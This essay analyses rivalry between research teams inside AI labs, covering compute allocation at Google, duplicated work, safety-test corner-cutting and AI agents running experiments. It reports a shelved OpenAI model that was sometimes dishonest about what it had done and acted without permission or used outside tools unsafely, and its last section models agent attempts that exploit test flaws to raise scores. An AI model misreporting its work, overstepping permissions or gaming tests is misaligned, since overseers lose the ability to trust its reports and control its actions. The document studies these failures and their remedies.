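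A few of the published cases are failures. Smith Corona, a typewriter manufacturer, tried many new products, from fax machines to computers, and still went bankrupt. Tencent's microblogging service failed to win users back from Sina Weibo.

China Mobile, a state-owned phone network, also let its branches and subsidiaries develop competing messaging apps. Its Beijing branch launched one called Jego for the 2008 Olympics. After the Games, China Mobile handed Jego to its research institute because free messages threatened the company's income from calls and texts. In June 2013, a subsidiary revised the app and released it without permission. The research institute complained to headquarters, which shut Jego down a month later.

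Murmann and Zhu think Tencent did better because it already had rules for sharing technology, let teams work outside their charters and settled disputes by asking what users would prefer. That is plausible, but we can't tell from one success and one failure which difference mattered. Both companies had an older business to protect, and at Tencent, too, the division running that business held back a new app. But Tencent's executives had a third team outside that division, and they let it continue.

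## Predictions and evidence for AI labs

In an AI lab, the approaches are research directions, such as different ways to design or train a model. The teams' shared budget is mostly computing power. The prizes are credit, promotion, extra computing power and having the team's work used in the lab's next model.

In Bloomberg's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), Tom McGrath, a researcher who left Google in 2023, said that some researchers at top labs work on language models for "the carrot of compute and promo" even if their real interests are elsewhere, and that those who work on other things may get no chips.

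Some of these prizes create more rivalry than others. Only one person can get a given promotion, and a chip that is running one team's experiment can't run another's. Rivalry for a place in the next model depends on whether the teams' work can be combined. If one team improves the training data and another speeds up training, the lab can use both improvements, so neither team loses when the other succeeds. But if both have redesigned the same component, the lab will use only one design. A leader can therefore reduce rivalry without changing the rewards by giving teams work that fits together.

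A lab can't quickly buy more computing power, even if it has the money. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says the company plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead. In the meantime, chips for one project usually have to come from another. He also says that frontier research at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, has first claim on capacity, even when this limits cloud sales. But some current and former employees told Bloomberg that researchers sometimes feel they lose out to paying customers. Both accounts could be true if the priority mainly benefits large training runs for Gemini, Google's flagship model, and leaves little for smaller projects.

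### How Google's researchers get chips

Google used to have two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind. Researchers at Google Brain pursued their own projects with little supervision. Each received credits to buy time on chips, at a price that rose and fell with demand. Some pooled theirs, or used the credits of teammates who were asleep or on vacation. DeepMind, based in London, had a more top-down structure. Google merged the two in 2023 to catch up with its competitors.

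Brain's credits supported many approaches at once without making chips a prize for the highest-ranked team. They also gave researchers less reason to lobby, since those with credits didn't have to persuade a leader to give them chips. But a run that needs most of the lab's chips would require most of its researchers to give up their credits, whereas a leader who allocates the chips can simply order the run.

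When a leader allocates the chips, staff have a reason to try to influence that leader's opinion. Bloomberg reports that access to computing power affects which projects DeepMind's researchers choose and which leaders they align themselves with. Anna Goldie, who left to co-found a startup, was glad she no longer had to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission". In the Wall Street Journal, Clark and colleagues report that executives across the industry are intervening personally in the scramble for computing power.

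Google had offered Goldie more computing power to stay. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, giving a manager more resources to stay misdirects money because it favors the manager of the weaker division. Nothing suggests that Goldie's work was weak, but a leader who gives computing power to the people most likely to leave will get the best use of it only if they also have the best projects.

Google cut the computing power of one of Noam Shazeer's teams before he announced his move to OpenAI, which Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) dates to June 2026. The cut is a clear example of two projects under one sponsor competing for the same resource, but it doesn't show that the two teams were working on the same problem. Outsiders can't judge whether the cut was a mistake without knowing what each project would have done with the chips.

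People leave for reasons besides computing power. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), current and former employees also mention Google's contract with the Pentagon and a feeling of being behind competitors. Google denies that its staff are leaving in large numbers over the contract and says it lost a smaller share of its AI staff in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier.

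No study appears to have compared rival teams inside Google's AI lab, so the evidence is journalism, much of it based on interviews with people who left. Models of races between AI companies can't replace such a study, because each company in those races controls its own chips.

### Speed: small trials and large runs

When each team had its own funding and succeeded at a constant rate, two teams finished in half the expected time of one. That advantage can disappear when the supply of chips is fixed. If two teams each get half the chips and progress half as fast, together they are as likely to succeed in any month as one team with all the chips. Splitting the chips between different methods still protects the lab if one method never works. A second team can also save time when the lab is short of people or ideas rather than chips, because it can use chips that would otherwise be idle.

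A lab loses more by splitting its computing power between rival teams when training runs are large. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power a month and two methods for training its next model. One method needs 400 units and the other needs 600, but the lab's leader doesn't know which is which. Small trials of both would take 40 units in total.

| Plan | Average months to a finished model |
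|---|---|
| Choose a method at random | 5.0 |
| Small trials that pick the better method 60% of the time | 5.2 |
| Small trials that pick the better method 80% of the time | 4.8 |
| Small trials that pick the better method 95% of the time | 4.5 |
| Full-size runs of both at once, stopping when one finishes | 8.0 |

The small trials save time only if they pick the better method more than 70% of the time. Running both methods at full size is by far the slowest plan, because each run gets only half the chips. Parallel work should therefore make a lab faster when small trials are informative, and slower when it takes chips from a large run.

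A lab may learn least from small trials when its goals are most ambitious. Wu gives the example of a computer scientist who wants an AI model to develop a new ability but doesn't know which design would produce it or how large the model must be. Suppose a design has a 50% chance of being sound. If a sound design would show the ability in 90% of small trials, a failed trial lowers that chance to 9%. If it would show the ability in only 20%, a failed trial lowers the chance only to 44%. In the second case, the lab has to pay for a larger run or abandon a design that may well work.

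Large runs and small projects compete for chips, as they did at Google. Andrew Dai, a former researcher there, told Bloomberg that a large training run in 2024 led the company to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and that some people abandoned their work as a result. In this case the large run took chips from the parallel projects, rather than the reverse. Google may have finished its model sooner because of the pause, but nobody outside the company knows what the paused projects would have produced.

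A lab that concentrates on a few priorities can also leave a promising direction without chips. Dai wanted to improve how models understand images and left to do it at a startup. Ioannis Antonoglou left in 2024. He believed that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, was the next frontier and that Google might not pursue it. A DeepMind employee told Axios that Google had neglected coding agents while defending its search business against ChatGPT.

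These accounts fit the idea that a lab with too few approaches will miss something. But startup founders have a reason to say that their old employers overlooked their ideas, and people rarely give interviews about ideas that a company was right to reject. In July 2026, Google's most powerful model in development was months late, and some staff blamed poor morale, which Google disputes. The delay alone can't show whether the lab was running too many projects or too few.

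### Duplication: shared tests and shared beliefs

AI researchers often compare methods on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. Suppose there are four possible ways to fix a weakness in a model, and exactly one will work. Suppose also that a benchmark points to the right one 40% of the time and otherwise to one of the other three at random.

If two teams each follow their own independent benchmark, at least one chooses the right method 64% of the time. If both follow the same benchmark, they choose the same method, and the chance falls to 40%. The leader could instead have one team follow the shared benchmark and assign the other one of the remaining methods at random, which would raise the chance to 60%.

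Shared data and beliefs have a similar effect. Two teams that use the same flawed data set may both reject a good method, and two teams that have read the same papers may start with the same idea. Duplication should therefore grow as teams share benchmarks, data and beliefs, unless somebody assigns them different work. But secrecy has drawbacks too. Tencent's closed-off teams had trouble sharing code and data, and in Nakajima's model the best results come from pooling information and then dividing up the search.

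Dai's description of Google suggests that many researchers are converging on the same product. Those who want more computing power often choose short-term questions whose answers could go into the next version of Gemini, because leaders find such work easier to justify. They may still be working on different problems. For example, one team might make Gemini cheaper to run while another makes it better at reading charts.

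To measure duplication, a researcher would need to know which experiments each team ran and how often one team repeated another's work without learning anything new. A lab's computing records could provide much of this, but Google has no obvious reason to publish its own.

The effects of merging Brain and DeepMind are difficult to judge from outside. Putting two labs under one leader should make it easier to stop repeated work, but may also reduce variety. Bloomberg reported that passion projects gave way to Gemini, which is consistent with a loss of variety. But ChatGPT had already pushed Google toward language models before the merger, and experiments were becoming more expensive, so Brain might have dropped many of its smaller projects anyway. The effects of Tencent's reorganization of its AI units in December 2025 are just as difficult to judge.

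Most of this evidence comes from Google. Meta, OpenAI and Chinese labs may allocate chips differently, and we can't tell from Google's experience whether their teams repeat more or less work.

### Corner-cutting: what a lab measures and who checks it

Safety tests can use the same chips as capabilities research, so a team that skips the tests may gain computing power as well as time. Suppose a team has 100 units of computing power and its safety tests need 10. If using those 10 units for research instead adds 2 units to the team's measured performance, skipping the tests is the same shortcut that was worth about $5,600 in a contest with a $100,000 prize spread.

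The temptation to skip safety tests is greater when chips are scarce, because the team has no other way to get the extra 10 units. A leader can remove this part of the temptation by reserving some chips only for safety tests, but the team could still save time by skipping them.

Who runs the tests also matters. Suppose 20% of finished models are unsafe, and an honest tester fails 80% of the unsafe models and 5% of the safe ones. A tester from the team that built the model might report only a quarter of the failures they find. A tester from a rival team might fail the same unsafe models as an honest tester, but also half of the safe ones.

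| Who runs the test | Chance that a model that passes is unsafe | Chance that a model that fails is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with no stake in the result | 5% | 80% |
| The team that built the model | 17% | 80% |
| A rival team | 9% | 29% |

A pass from the model's own team lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only from 20% to 17%. The rival team catches as many unsafe models as the neutral tester but raises so many false alarms that the leader may start to ignore its warnings. Teams should therefore cut corners most often when their rank depends on visible capability and the checks are weak, or when the competing teams run the checks themselves.

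The accounts of Google's disputes over chips don't describe any team skipping tests to get ahead of another. That isn't strong evidence that teams don't skip tests, because a team that did would try to hide it.

The evidence is better on one remedy, a release standard, which is a minimum that every model must meet however capable it is. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than the company's earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But in internal tests it did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when doing so might be unsafe.

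Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI's decision to shelve it shows that a lab can reject a model for safety reasons even when it is more capable than the one before. The decision would have been weaker evidence if the model had also disappointed in other ways, because OpenAI would have given up less by shelving it.

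The case isn't evidence that OpenAI's teams were rivals or that anyone there cut corners. A model can become less honest during training even if everyone does their job carefully. We also can't tell from one rejected model how many unsafe models pass a standard. Zeff calls the case rare, which could mean that most models meet the standard or that labs seldom enforce one.

A release standard also applies only once a model is finished. By then, the lab has paid to train the model and may have promised customers a date, so it has a lot to lose by enforcing the standard. Testing earlier versions would let the lab catch some failures before it had spent as much, although some faults may appear only in the finished model. The standard also doesn't cover employees who use the model before release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wants its models to be safe inside the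 company as well as after release.

### When AI agents run the experiments

AI agents can now do part of the research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how well they choose experiments. In each of eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, carries out the experiments. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a type of AI chip, or after 120 hours in total.

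The score is a multiplier on computing power, so a researcher who reaches the same result with half as much experimental computing gets twice the score. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used their best attempt on each task for comparison. The best AI model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as those experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. On average, its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' runs.

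Cheaper attempts should lead a sponsor to fund more of them. In the example where success is worth $100 million and each approach costs $5 million and has an independent 20% chance of success, the sponsor does best by funding seven. If the whole cost fell to a thirtieth, the best number would rise to 22. But suppose $4 million of the $5 million pays for computing power, and agents cut only the other $1 million to a thirtieth. Each approach then costs about $4.03 million, and the best number rises only to eight. Agents therefore strengthen the case for parallel work most on problems that researchers can study with small, cheap experiments.

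Running experiments in series can be better because a team can use earlier results to choose each new experiment. Suppose a team is looking for the best value of a training setting, and results get steadily worse on either side of that value. Ten experiments run at once, at evenly spaced values, narrow the search to about 18% of the original range, while ten run in series can narrow it to about 1.3%. The team would need about 150 experiments to get that close in a single round.

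Running experiments one at a time takes longer but costs less, and this tradeoff is much steeper when the team learns from its failures. The more a team learns from each result, the more it gains by waiting for that result before starting the next experiment. The wait may hardly matter if each experiment takes an hour, but if each takes a month, the lab may prefer to run several at once even though that uses more chips.

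Sherburn's results don't show how a lab should divide its computing power, because they don't compare one long attempt with several shorter ones. A lab could use the 2.3-fold saving to finish one attempt sooner or to run more attempts. The leading models' efficiency scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their scores for the final result have kept doubling at the same pace as before, about every 14.6 months. This suggests that agents' speed at reaching a given result has improved faster than the best result they can reach. If an agent stops improving early, a fresh attempt with a different idea may be a better use of the remaining computing power.

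### Many copies of one researcher

A lab can run hundreds of copies of one AI model, but they may all produce the same ideas. Suppose 20% of attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent, at least one of three succeeds 49% of the time. Suppose instead that the model can produce a workable idea for only a quarter of problems, and that each attempt at those problems succeeds 80% of the time. The average success rate is still 20%, but at least one of three attempts succeeds only 24.8% of the time, and more attempts can't raise that above 25%.

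If a success is worth $100 million, the second attempt is worth $16 million in the first case and $4 million in the second. A leader who knows only the average success rate can't tell which case applies, but running several attempts on each of a set of past problems would help. If the successes cluster on the same few problems, the lab needs different ideas more than additional copies.

The evidence on whether agents think alike is only indirect. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' research proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The proposals matched the scientists' broad directions but were much further from their concrete approaches.

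That comparison doesn't measure how similar the agents' proposals are to each other. Each agent could miss the scientists' approaches in a different way, which would add variety. Using several different models, or giving each agent different papers to read, might make the proposals less correlated, but a lab would have to test whether it did.

People may also be better than agents at deciding what to work on. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best AI model agreed with experienced researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. In the example where a leader gave the favorite $16 million of a $20 million budget, it had to be the better method about 74% of the time for that split to beat an even one. An agent's rate of agreement with experts may differ from how often it picks the better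 method, but a leader who has only an agent's ranking probably shouldn't put most of the budget into its top choice.

Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar division in political science in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. If the same is true of AI research, a lab could have people choose varied questions and give each to a different agent, which would also prevent some duplication.

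### Shortcuts without a motive

Tournament theory assumes that people dislike effort and want the prize. An AI agent doesn't need a promotion, and it isn't clear that it dislikes effort, so the theory is of little help in predicting how a prize would affect it. But a lab that runs many agents and keeps the best result can still end up rewarding shortcuts.

Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of containing a shortcut that adds 10 points to its score, perhaps because the agent found a flaw in the test. Scores otherwise vary by luck, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the lab runs ten attempts and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that the winner contains a shortcut is about 29%. With 100 attempts, it is about 52%.

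The lab selects the shortcuts by choosing the highest score, even though no agent in this example is trying to beat another and the share of attempts with shortcuts never changes. More attempts make a good result more likely, but they make the top score less trustworthy. The lab can check only the winner, as long as it uses a new test that doesn't have the same flaw. This takes far less work than checking every attempt. If the winner fails, the lab has to check the runner-up in the same way.
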